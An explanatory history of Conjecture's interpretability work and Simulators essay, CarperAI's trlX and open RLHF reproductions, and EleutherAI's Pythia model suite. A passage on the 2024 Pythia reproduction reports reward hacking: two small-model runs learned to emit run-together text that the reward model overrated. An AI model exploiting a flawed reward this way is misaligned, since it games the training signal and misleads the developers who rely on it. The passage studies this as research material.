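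Conjecture's researchers tested three predictions. One was that the several meanings of a polysemantic direction would separate into regions with one meaning each. They grouped nearby activations with a clustering algorithm and found that most groups did have a single meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2. They got similar groups from the spline codes alone. For text, Conjecture's first big project used the test set of the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset. The clustering result only weakly supports polytopes in particular, because almost any theory would predict that nearby activations have similar meanings. The researchers also used a standard method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2, and these were largely monosemantic too, across many polytopes, which fits the older view that directions represent features rather well.

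They also expected a network to put more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured the density of boundaries between two activations a and b as

density(a, b) = Hamming distance between their codes ÷ ordinary distance between a and b.

In InceptionV1, boundary density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. This is the paper's best evidence that boundaries are related to meaning.

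Last, they predicted that scaling an activation up or down would change the classifier's answer where polytope boundaries were dense. Boundaries clustered about halfway between a typical activation and zero. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the classifier kept changing its answer. Black and colleagues concluded that polytope boundaries mark only the lower limit of the range of scales in which a direction keeps its meaning.

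The account is exact only for networks with ReLU or similar functions. Large language models usually have smoother functions, which blur the edges, and their attention layers multiply activations from different tokens together. Black and colleagues had not worked out how to handle this. They also could not break a network into parts that a person could understand separately, and they said they weren't sure the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They noticed that clustering is an extreme case of describing an activation by a few features from a large set, because it allows only one feature at a time. Sparse autoencoders allow several, and Conjecture researchers published a first report on them in December 2022.

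### Reading weights by singular value decomposition

Beren Millidge and Black tried a simpler method in late 2022. Black said it was mostly Millidge's work. They left activations aside and looked at a transformer's weight matrices, which do not change with the input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the input's component along the direction vᵢ by the number sᵢ and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The pieces are ordered from the largest sᵢ to the smallest, so the first ones show the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly.

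Every layer of a GPT-style model reads from a shared running activation and adds its output back to it. At the end, the model multiplies that activation by a final matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. Millidge and Black multiplied each singular vector that lies in the same space as the running activation by that final matrix, then looked at the tokens with the highest scores. If a vector had a meaning, its top tokens ought to share a theme.

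The tokens for a direction often shared a theme. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one attention head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another had a direction with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The first direction usually just grouped together very common tokens. Matrices of random numbers produced no themes.

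Millidge and Black checked 40 directions by hand in each layer's feed-forward part, 960 in all, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable when roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. Doing the same for the attention heads of the largest GPT-2 would have taken an estimated 330 hours, so for a wider survey they asked GPT-3 to name each direction's theme and then asked it whether the name was right. Conjecture's founding announcement had proposed this kind of automatic labelling. By this method, about 70 to 80% of the top 30 directions were interpretable in three sizes of GPT-2, with more in the later layers.

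That figure is somewhat doubtful. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the second question only partly corrected this. The researchers had found by hand that later directions in the ranking made less sense, but GPT-3 found no decline. They called this a major inconsistency and did not resolve it.

They also tried editing a matrix by subtracting one piece sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, which removes one direction and leaves the others intact. Removing the fire direction made the word "fire" clearly less probable after a prompt that called for it, and removing the ice direction made "fire" more probable. A single removal rarely changed the text the model wrote, though, because other layers had much of the same effect.

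Readers raised two technical objections. The first was that when two singular values sᵢ are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix mixes the corresponding directions, so those directions may not be meaningful individually. Millidge and Black replied that the values were reasonably well spaced. The second was that SVD gives no more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it cannot recover all the features if a network stores more features than that. At best, a direction would average several related features. Millidge and Black conceded this point and said they were already looking at sparse methods because of it.

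A reader also asked how this work fit with the polytope lens, which stressed nonlinearity, when this work treated the model as largely linear. The team acknowledged that the two conflicted; it was trying several views at once to see which held up. The linear view has probably done better since, at least for a model's running activation, which changes only by addition.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which looks for features directly in weights, credits Millidge and Black with noticing that SVD often gives interpretable directions. More recently, *Beyond Components* uses SVD to split attention heads and feed-forward parts into singular directions, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* presents SVD of the feed-forward weights as a less compute-intensive alternative to training sparse autoencoders. These two papers may not have been influenced by Conjecture, because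 SVD dates from the nineteenth century and any researcher might try it on a matrix.

### GPT as a simulator

Conjecture's most widely read work of 2022 was *Simulators*, an essay without experiments, published in September under the pseudonym janus. It is about what kind of thing a GPT model is. Earlier alignment theory had mostly dealt with agents, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, yet with the right prompt it could write the words of a character who plans, lies or argues.

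In the essay, janus answered by distinguishing the model, called a simulator, from the characters it produces, called simulacra. To generate text, a program picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the text to a situation that develops under them. The laws of physics govern both animals, which have goals, and rocks, which have none, but the laws don't have the animals' goals. Similarly, a model can produce a hero and a villain in one story and drop them both when the scene changes.

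From this, janus derived what the essay called the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any competence up to the model's own limit. A very capable predictor might therefore produce a dangerous character without being an agent itself. Its training would also give it no direct incentive to control its own prompts, because its output is never fed back to it during training.

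*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, which ryan_greenblatt published in February 2023, objected to the word "simulator" and argued that researchers should instead ask what the model would predict for the next token. The text a model produces this way does not correspond to a single simulated reality. If a story mentions a princess's dress without giving its colour, the model's output contains no colour for it until somebody asks. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed, and wrote that he and his co-authors had chosen "predictor" for their own work for similar reasons.

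Other critics thought the essay understated what prediction demands. For example, a web page might list numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right reaches the product first and must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. The training objective can therefore push a model to solve problems that no character in the text solved, so it is misleading to think of the model as an imitator of people.

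Neither objection refutes the distinction between a network and the characters it produces, and some people who disliked the word said the essay had improved their thinking. But its larger claims are hard to test, because janus offered a way to talk about models without an experiment that might have shown it to be wrong. The essay also described models trained only to predict text. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, and companies have since further trained their models to answer as one consistent assistant, so the essay's description fits them less directly.

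### Epistemology and the Refine incubator

Shimi's side of the company studied how alignment researchers reason. It planned to map the different approaches to alignment, translate between them, and recover ideas that people had abandoned too soon. The forum LessWrong lists his post *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* on its page *Conjecture (org)*, along with others that explain why alignment is hard and why researchers should attack it from many angles.

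Conjecture put that last belief into practice with Refine, an incubator meant to help newcomers develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones. Conjecture had said in its founding announcement that Shimi would oversee both the incubator and the hosting of independent researchers with outside funding. Refine's first cohort had five people, who reported their progress in posts on the Alignment Forum.

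By November 2022 Conjecture had decided not to run another cohort in the foreseeable future. The small pilot had not produced the radically different research agendas Conjecture wanted. Leahy and colleagues judged it a better way to bring people into the field than to do research. They reported that most participants valued it mainly for immersing them in the field and showing them where the hard parts lay.

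### The company's review after eight months

On 23 November 2022, the three founders and Chris Scammell published the review that gave this verdict. They criticised nearly everything the company had done, writing that most of the work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" and that effort did not count, because trying hard would not make the problem any easier.

Leahy and colleagues judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something new with a model. By that test the polytope work had negligible practical use, and they had spent too long polishing it. *Simulators* had been popular and had probably helped newcomers, but experienced researchers had not found it useful, and it had taken months. The epistemology posts had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it. No other organisation had publicly adopted Conjecture's rules for keeping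 dangerous results private.

Leahy and colleagues were happier with Conjecture's practical work. They thought the software its small engineering team had built for running and studying large models was comparable to that of many large industry labs. Conjecture had also become stable enough to handle the money and administration for two London programmes that train people to do alignment research, ARENA and a cohort of SERI MATS. Leahy and colleagues called this a bright spot, but stressed that it was not direct progress on alignment either.

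Fundraising had distracted the founders, who spent much of their time courting the usual alignment funders and for a few months shaped their research to be easy for those funders to follow. In hindsight, they wished they had started on products sooner and raised more from venture capitalists. The review also mentions "recent events" that had made funding worse, presumably the collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX earlier that month.

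Conjecture therefore narrowed its research to one agenda and replaced long projects with quick cycles. The interpretability team said it had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The company also planned to publish rougher work sooner. It was setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to try out products, and had begun working on cooperation between AI labs, which its founders had at first thought hopeless.

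The replies on the Alignment Forum were friendly but pointed to some tensions in the plan. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported publishing short experiments and broadly agreed that Conjecture had not yet got at the core of the problem. Ben Pace put the company's competence at about the 88th percentile of his predictions, but worried that products could be "the beginning of the end" for its focus on alignment. Alex Flint said that people who had made real progress seemed to have done so by thinking about the problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture chose what to do in a two-week sprint.

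Flint's question was a good one, because shorter cycles suit experiments on a trained model, where a failed idea takes up only a few days, but Conjecture had also set out to answer conceptual questions that may take years. The polytope project may have run too long, but two weeks would probably not have been enough to develop the theory it needed. In a 2024 retrospective, Conjecture described this period as a broad search, with "many months of dead ends", that finished when it settled on cognitive emulation, a plan for building AI systems whose reasoning people can follow and control.

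## CarperAI and the open reproduction of RLHF, 2022 onward

In spring 2022, while Leahy and Black were setting up Conjecture, Louis Castricato started CarperAI to focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. OpenAI had recently used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model a hundred times larger without this training. As with GPT-3, outsiders could use InstructGPT only through OpenAI's servers.

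### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI had worked out much of the method in 2020 on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts. Summaries are short and bad ones are usually easy to recognise, so CarperAI and later groups used the same task to check their own code.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train a pretrained language model a little further, still to predict the next token, on examples of the behaviour they want. For summarisation, the examples were 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries.

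They then train a reward model. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers copy the fine-tuned model and replace its last part, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number r for the whole answer. They adjust the copy to reduce

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

The function σ converts the difference between the two rewards into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would pick the answer they did.

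| Reward gap | Estimated probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

A reward model that gives both answers the same reward has a loss of 0.69, and one that ranks them wrongly has a higher loss. Wrongly ranked pairs also affect training more, because the slope of the loss is σ − 1, which is −0.27 when the gap between the two rewards is +1 and −0.73 when it is −1. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it. Developers therefore choose a zero point afterwards, for example by shifting all the rewards so that human-written summaries average zero.

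The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. But the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores for strange ones mean little, so a model that chased the reward alone could drift into text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, write the reward that PPO maximises as

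R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL[π(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_SFT the fine-tuned model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_SFT(y | x) over answers sampled from π. If the trained model gives an answer 100 times the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it, the difference for that answer is ln 100, about 4.6, and with Huang and colleagues' β of 0.05 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. A very large β would keep the model almost where it started, while a very small one would let it exploit the reward model's mistakes.

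### From CARP to CarperAI

Castricato came to RLHF through work on fiction. In 2021 he, Biderman, Gao and other EleutherAI members looked for an automatic way to judge stories. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) collected 1.3 million pairs of story passages and critiques from over 80,000 stories. Their model, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), borrows its training method from CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. CARP scores how well a story matches a critique, so a researcher can write "this scene is confusing" and test the remark against a new story without further training. Its scores agreed with human judgements better than those of language models that the team had prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

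A reward model also stands in for a human reader. According to EleutherAI, Castricato finished a preference-learning project in late 2021, felt he had outgrown a single Discord channel, and noticed that nobody was building an open counterpart to InstructGPT. The project was presumably CARP, which would explain the new lab's name.

In October 2022 CarperAI, which then called itself a lab within EleutherAI, announced that it would publish a language model trained to follow instructions. It planned to use RLHF and to follow the Chinchilla rule for the amount of training text. EleutherAI and the start-up Multi would train the underlying model, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. Stability AI's name also appeared at the foot of the announcement, and Humanloop described the project on its website as a partnership with Stability AI.

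By early 2023 CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and over 40 volunteers. It had released two software libraries, trlX for RLHF and OpenELM for evolutionary search over programs. In OpenELM, a language model proposes changes to a program and the search keeps the versions that do best.

### How trlX fitted RLHF onto available hardware

CarperAI released trlX a week before it announced the model, and described the library as the first public implementation of RLHF that could handle models with billions of parameters. In the documentation, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the developers credited Leandro von Werra's earlier library, TRL, as their inspiration. Several people had worked on both CARP and trlX, including Castricato. The contributor "shahbuland", who made 34 of the library's 337 recorded changes, was evidently Shahbuland Matiana, the CARP paper's first author.

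The main obstacle was memory. During PPO the GPUs have to hold the model in training, an unchanged copy of it for the KL penalty, a reward model of similar size, and a value network, which estimates the final reward partway through an answer. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to save memory.

The developers took one design, called Hydra, from DeepMind. It keeps a model's lower layers fixed during training, so the model in training and its unchanged copy can share them, and only the upper layers are stored twice. Havrilla and colleagues tested this on the simple task of writing text with a positive tone, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. They could freeze about half the layers before the best achievable reward fell, which saved nearly half the memory for the larger models. Freezing layers also kept the model closer to its starting point, in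 some cases so close that they could drop the KL penalty.

The other is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, W + ABᵀ, where A and B are tall, thin matrices. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, these matrices, with one column each, came to 0.03% of the total. Training the model this way took a third of the memory and still reached the maximum reward on the same simple task.

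For models above about 20 billion parameters, trlX split the work over many machines with EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX code or NVIDIA's NeMo. Havrilla and colleagues report training models of up to 70 billion parameters this way. In their measurements, Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat library was faster than trlX at all four model sizes, slightly at 1.3 billion parameters and by more than three-quarters at around 60 billion, though they called trlX's speed competitive. The comparison is unfair to trlX at the two largest sizes because Microsoft's figures came from LoRA training, which takes less computation.

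trlX also offered a way to skip the most expensive part, which is generating fresh answers. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) learns from answers that already exist. CarperAI simply labelled each preferred answer +1 and each rejected one −1, which worked better than labelling them with the reward model's scores. Havrilla and colleagues thought that the reward model sometimes ranked a pair the wrong way round and so added noise. With ILQL and LoRA, GPT-NeoX-20B reached its best reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs. Without LoRA it needed 156 minutes on 32 GPUs, about eleven times the GPU time.

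Some experiments still required a lot of hardware. The dialogue example in CarperAI's *Examples* was written for a machine with eight 80-gigabyte NVIDIA A100 GPUs, seven to train GPT-J and one to run the reward model.

### Reproducing the summaries

In January 2023, CarperAI published *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases walkthrough of the summarisation experiment using GPT-J. After PPO, the model scored lower than the fine-tuned model on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. OpenAI had seen the same drop. The drop would be expected if people prefer summaries that do not closely resemble the ones Reddit users write, but it means that ROUGE cannot show whether RLHF worked.

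Havrilla and colleagues asked people to choose between summaries. At about 6 and 20 billion parameters, the annotators preferred the PPO model's summary to the fine-tuned model's over 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO but used much less computing. Havrilla and colleagues wrote that their models won at rates comparable to those in OpenAI's original work, but OpenAI's figure measured how often people preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. The result is good evidence that trlX's RLHF improved on fine-tuning, but it does not establish that the summaries were as good as OpenAI's.

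They did the same with dialogue, using comparisons that Anthropic published. The PPO models beat their fine-tuned counterparts at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. They also measured the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that can come with this kind of training, with the following results for GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Training after the base model | LAMBADA, last word of a passage | TriviaQA |
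|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 25.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.5% | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 52.9% | 3.7% |
| PPO without fine-tuning | 61.8% | 22.7% |
| ILQL | 70.9% | 25.1% |

They concluded that the tax came mainly from supervised fine-tuning. The trivia scores support this, although a model trained to chat may also score lower because its answers are in a form the test doesn't accept. The LAMBADA scores are less clear. PPO alone lowered this model's score by ten percentage points, but raised the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score from 56.4% to 60.5%. Skipping fine-tuning worked only for the two larger sizes, since the smaller models could not raise their reward without it.

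Human comparisons cost money, so CarperAI looked for a substitute. It asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which of two answers people had preferred, and the model was right 64% of the time. CarperAI's best reward model, trained on human choices, was right 71% of the time. CarperAI then trained a reward model on the assumption that a larger model's answer is always better than a smaller one's, but it agreed with human choices only 61% of the time.

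### What became of the promised model and of CarperAI

Havrilla and colleagues published all the models from these experiments, but they had trained them from existing base models, using public data that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected. The RLHF version of GPT-NeoX-20B comes closest to what CarperAI had promised, because its base model happened to roughly follow the Chinchilla rule. But that base model was already about eight months old when CarperAI announced its plan to train a new one, and the feedback did not come from Scale or Humanloop.

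In April 2023 Stability AI released StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that CarperAI had trained with RLHF. It was derived from Meta's LLaMA, whose licence barred commercial use, so it was not the freely usable model that CarperAI had promised academics and start-ups. In the same month OpenAssistant, a different volunteer project, released its own instruction-following models. Stanley (2023), in *open assistant release*, described four months of work on the project with LAION. The volunteers had collected over 50,000 pairs of instructions and responses in several languages and published them under a licence that allowed commercial use.

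CarperAI seems to have gradually stopped being a separate group. In March 2023 EleutherAI listed it among three groups whose founders had left to start their own organisations. When the trlX paper appeared that December, three of its ten authors gave both CarperAI and Stability AI as their employers, and Castricato gave CarperAI. *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a short abstract about the same library for a workshop on 6 December, listed him under EleutherAI instead. He later co-founded SynthLabs, a start-up that works on training models after their initial training.

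Development of trlX stopped soon afterwards. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to 8 January 2024. People still find the library. The index records over 4,600 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) and seven new problem reports in a year with no code changes.

### The 2024 reproduction on Pythia

Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase wrote their RLHF code from scratch instead of using trlX. But they trained EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

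Huang and colleagues wanted to reproduce OpenAI's finding that RLHF works better as models grow. CarperAI's experiments could not show this, because Havrilla and colleagues had compared each model only with a fine-tuned model of the same size. Huang and colleagues compared every model with the same human-written summaries and repeated each run with four random seeds. The reward models' accuracy at predicting human choices rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%. The best of the largest models beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released, but this is less impressive because both are at least twice its size.

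GPT-3.5 judged these comparisons, so the 80% figure reflects one model's judgments. PPO's summaries were also longer than the fine-tuned models', and longer summaries tended to win. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, PPO still did better.

Much of their paper is a list of 25 implementation details, several of which decide whether training works at all:

- Many programs use the same token to end a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used two separate tokens.
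- The reward model's score means something only at the token that ends the answer. If a summary has no such token within the length limit, their program gives it a reward of −1.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same answer a different probability each time. That spoils both the KL penalty and PPO's updates, so they turned it off.
- The value network starts as a copy of the reward model, which makes the early updates more reliable.

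Some of the advice does not carry over between codebases. Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, improved performance significantly. When Huang and colleagues tried a version of this, their model's summaries got shorter and won fewer comparisons, though the change made little difference when summaries of equal length were compared.

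In two of the runs with the smallest model, the model learned to produce text that its reward model scored too highly, and the KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 means penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward rose by more than that, so the training objective still improved. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and when Huang and colleagues read them, they found whole sentences with the spaces left out. Havrilla and colleagues had seen similar overfitting in dialogue and dealt with it by using larger batches and stopping early.

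### Fully open post-training in 2025 and 2026

Post-training is the general name for everything developers do to a model after its ordinary training, including RLHF. Many open projects moved to a cheaper method that avoids PPO, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the same pairwise loss but defines the reward as

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) ÷ π_SFT(y | x)),

so that the model being trained is its own reward model. The developers need no separate reward model and generate no answers during training. Huang and colleagues found that this built-in reward picked the human favourite less often than an ordinary reward model did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. DPO was nevertheless good enough for well-known models such as Zephyr 7B and Tulu 70B.

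Tülu came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that has done the most to make post-training fully open, with public data, code and weights. It published the whole recipe for Tülu 3 in late 2024, and a year later it also released the pretraining text for Olmo 3. For most other well-known open models, only the weights are public. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described how it had trained the model, but did not release the training data. The fully open models are also much smaller than the largest open-weight ones, with Olmo 3 going up to 32 billion parameters.

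Reinforcement learning on language models now covers much more than learning what people prefer, and trlX handles little of it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites trlX alongside OpenRLHF, another RLHF library, and many newer systems, including one from DeepSeek that provides isolated computers where AI agents can practise tasks.

### Did open RLHF help safety research or spread capability?

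CarperAI presented its work as a contribution to safety. It wrote in its announcement that RLHF "dramatically reduces" risks such as misinformation and social bias, and that researchers outside the large companies needed an open model to study. It also wrote there that RLHF made models more useful and would enable many new applications and companies.

CarperAI's published models lean towards usefulness. For the dialogue experiments, Havrilla and colleagues trained only on the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's data. They told human evaluators to ignore harm when a user asked for something harmful, because complying counts as helpful. This training does not specifically teach a model to refuse requests. The method itself does not make a model safe either, because trlX maximises whatever reward its user supplies, such as the number of times a model writes "cats" in one of CarperAI's examples.

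There is some evidence that safety researchers used trlX. The code for *explore establish exploit llms*, a project that searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, includes a copy of the library. Judging by user names, Paul Bricman, who took part in Conjecture's Refine incubator, and Mikita Balesni, who later worked at Apollo Research, both reported problems with it. These are a few cases among the thousands of people who starred the project, and there is no comparable count of commercial users.

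TRL already existed, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023, and DPO soon made the hardest engineering unnecessary for many purposes. Without CarperAI's trlX, outsiders would therefore probably have had a usable tool only some months later. This equally limits the harm trlX could have done by spreading capability and the credit it deserves for safety research.

The safety argument is stronger for the Pythia reproduction. An alignment researcher studying how a model comes to exploit a flawed reward needs examples of it happening, along with the reward model and the training records. A company building a product would normally discard such runs, but Huang and colleagues published theirs, including the two in which the model learned to leave out spaces.

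## Pythia and the evaluation harness: open tools for studying language models

Nobody had seriously asked for the checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B, but Biderman built her next project around checkpoints and published all of them for download. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of 16 language models designed for comparing different sizes of model and different points in training. EleutherAI released the first version on 16 December 2022 and counted two papers citing it within a week.

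### Why earlier models were hard to compare

Many researchers compared GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B to study how a model's size affects its behavior, but EleutherAI had not designed them as one family. Its volunteers had trained them with different code, on slightly different versions of the Pile in different orders, and had changed the tokenizer along the way. If a model with 20 billion parameters recited its training text more often than one with 3 billion, the cause could be its size or any of these other differences.

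Other model families also had gaps. Meta published its OPT models without the training text, and with fewer than ten checkpoints for the three sizes that had any. BLOOM came closer, but when its training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem. They did not record what they skipped, so the BLOOM models were not all trained on exactly the same text.

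### Eight sizes and one order of data

Pythia's eight sizes are 70, 160 and 410 million and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy from which they had removed near-duplicate documents. Within each version, every model received the same batches in the same order:

1,024 passages × 2,048 tokens = 2,097,152 tokens per step

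2,097,152 × 143,000 steps ≈ 300 billion tokens.

The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models did not quite finish one pass. (A pass was probably about that long for GPT-NeoX-20B too, since it used the same tokenizer, although its developers reported 300 billion tokens.) The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it began a second pass at about step 98,700.

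For each model, Biderman and colleagues saved the untrained starting point, ten early checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step:

1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 for all 16.

They also published a program that rebuilds the batches, so a researcher can read exactly what a model saw between two checkpoints.

The Pythia team put uniformity ahead of performance. All the models run their attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, as GPT-J does, although earlier work had suggested that this hurts models below 6 billion parameters. They still did about as well as OPT models of the same size. Removing duplicates from the training data, which other researchers had recommended, made little difference. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 70.5% on LAMBADA when trained with duplicates and 71.0% without them.

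The first 16 models had small inconsistencies in batch size and learning rate, so the team retrained them all and replaced them in March 2023. Altogether this took 544,280 NVIDIA A100 GPU-hours, which Stability AI paid for. The team did not repeat runs with different random starting weights, because 25 repetitions would have cost about $10 million. A difference between two Pythia models could therefore be due to chance in one training run.

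### Swapping pronouns late in training

In the first of three case studies, Biderman and colleagues asked whether the pronouns in the training text cause a model's gender stereotypes. For four model sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training, about 10,000 steps, from a checkpoint, using the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried repeating the last 21%.

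They tested the results on two benchmarks, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. Each WinoBias sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace one of the occupations. A score of 0.5 means no preference for the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyped one.

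The swap lowered the WinoBias score at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from a bias towards stereotypes to a bias against them. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, most clearly for the larger models, but they varied so much during training that the researchers wondered how reliable the test was. LAMBADA scores hardly changed.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, since only the pronouns differed. It does not show which mixture of pronouns would produce an unbiased model, because the team tried only the extreme case. The effect may also be larger than the same amount of altered text would have had earlier in training, since later training data tends to influence models more. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that the general problem of choosing training data to produce a desired rate of some behaviour is still open, and that researchers on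 gender bias have yet to build on the Pythia experiment.

### Does a passage's place in training affect memorisation?

The next case study began with the guess that a model gradually works new text into its general knowledge. If so, the model should most often reproduce word for word the text it was trained on last, because it has had the least time to absorb that text. Developers could then protect private data by putting it early in training.

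To find out, the team gave the 12-billion model the first 32 tokens of every training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model then produced the next 32 tokens exactly. They counted memorised passages in each batch of 512. If a passage's place in training makes no difference, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding k memorised passages in a batch is

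P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

with the same average λ from beginning to end. The counts fitted very well, and the team concluded that order had little effect.

But this test would miss a gradual trend. If λ had risen steadily from 0.9 to 1.1 over the run, an increase of over a fifth, the variance of all the counts together would be about 1.003 times their average. In a perfect Poisson distribution the two are equal, and a difference that small wouldn't be visible on a plot.

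Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, examined the deduplicated Pythia models with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. They defined memorisation as the effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict it. Nobody can observe how the same model would have done without that passage, so they used held-out text as a stand-in:

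memorisation = (rise in score for trained text) − (rise in score for held-out text).

Each passage's score is the log-probability the model gives the whole passage. The method compares how much this score rises for passages the model trained on and for held-out passages, from just before that training to some later checkpoint. If the score rises by 120 for the trained passages and by 100 for the held-out ones, the estimated effect of training on those passages is 20. The method assumes that both scores would have risen equally had the model trained on neither set.

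Lesci and colleagues applied this to 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at checkpoints throughout the first pass over the data. Models partly memorised each passage when they first saw it, most strongly early in training, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the pass they had forgotten much of what they had memorised, and they remembered the most recent passages best. Larger models retained more, and the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable.

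So the original guess was right and the Pythia paper's conclusion was wrong, as Biderman and colleagues accept in the 2026 position paper. They present the episode as a model of good science because they had stated the prediction before testing it. The practical advice barely changes. The Pythia paper had already suggested putting sensitive text first so that developers would notice any memorisation before the run finished, and Lesci and colleagues also recommend putting it early, because the model will forget more of it.

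Traces of the training order can last a long time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to tell whether one model descends from another by checking whether it assigns higher probability to text that came later in the suspected parent's training. Applied to a Pythia checkpoint from step 70,000 and another 70,000 steps later, the test still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶, though with 40,000 samples a rank correlation of only about 0.09 is enough to produce a value that small. The signal shows only across thousands of passages, which fits with earlier work, cited in the position paper, in which attempts to tell whether a Pythia model had trained on one particular passage did barely better than guessing.

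### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to see when in training, and at what model size, models start to do better at arithmetic with common numbers, as GPT-J did. They asked the deduplicated models questions such as "What is 23 times 7?", with the first number from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number had occurred in the text the model had seen by that checkpoint. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of first numbers and the rarest tenth, for multiplication with four solved examples in the prompt.

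| Training step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

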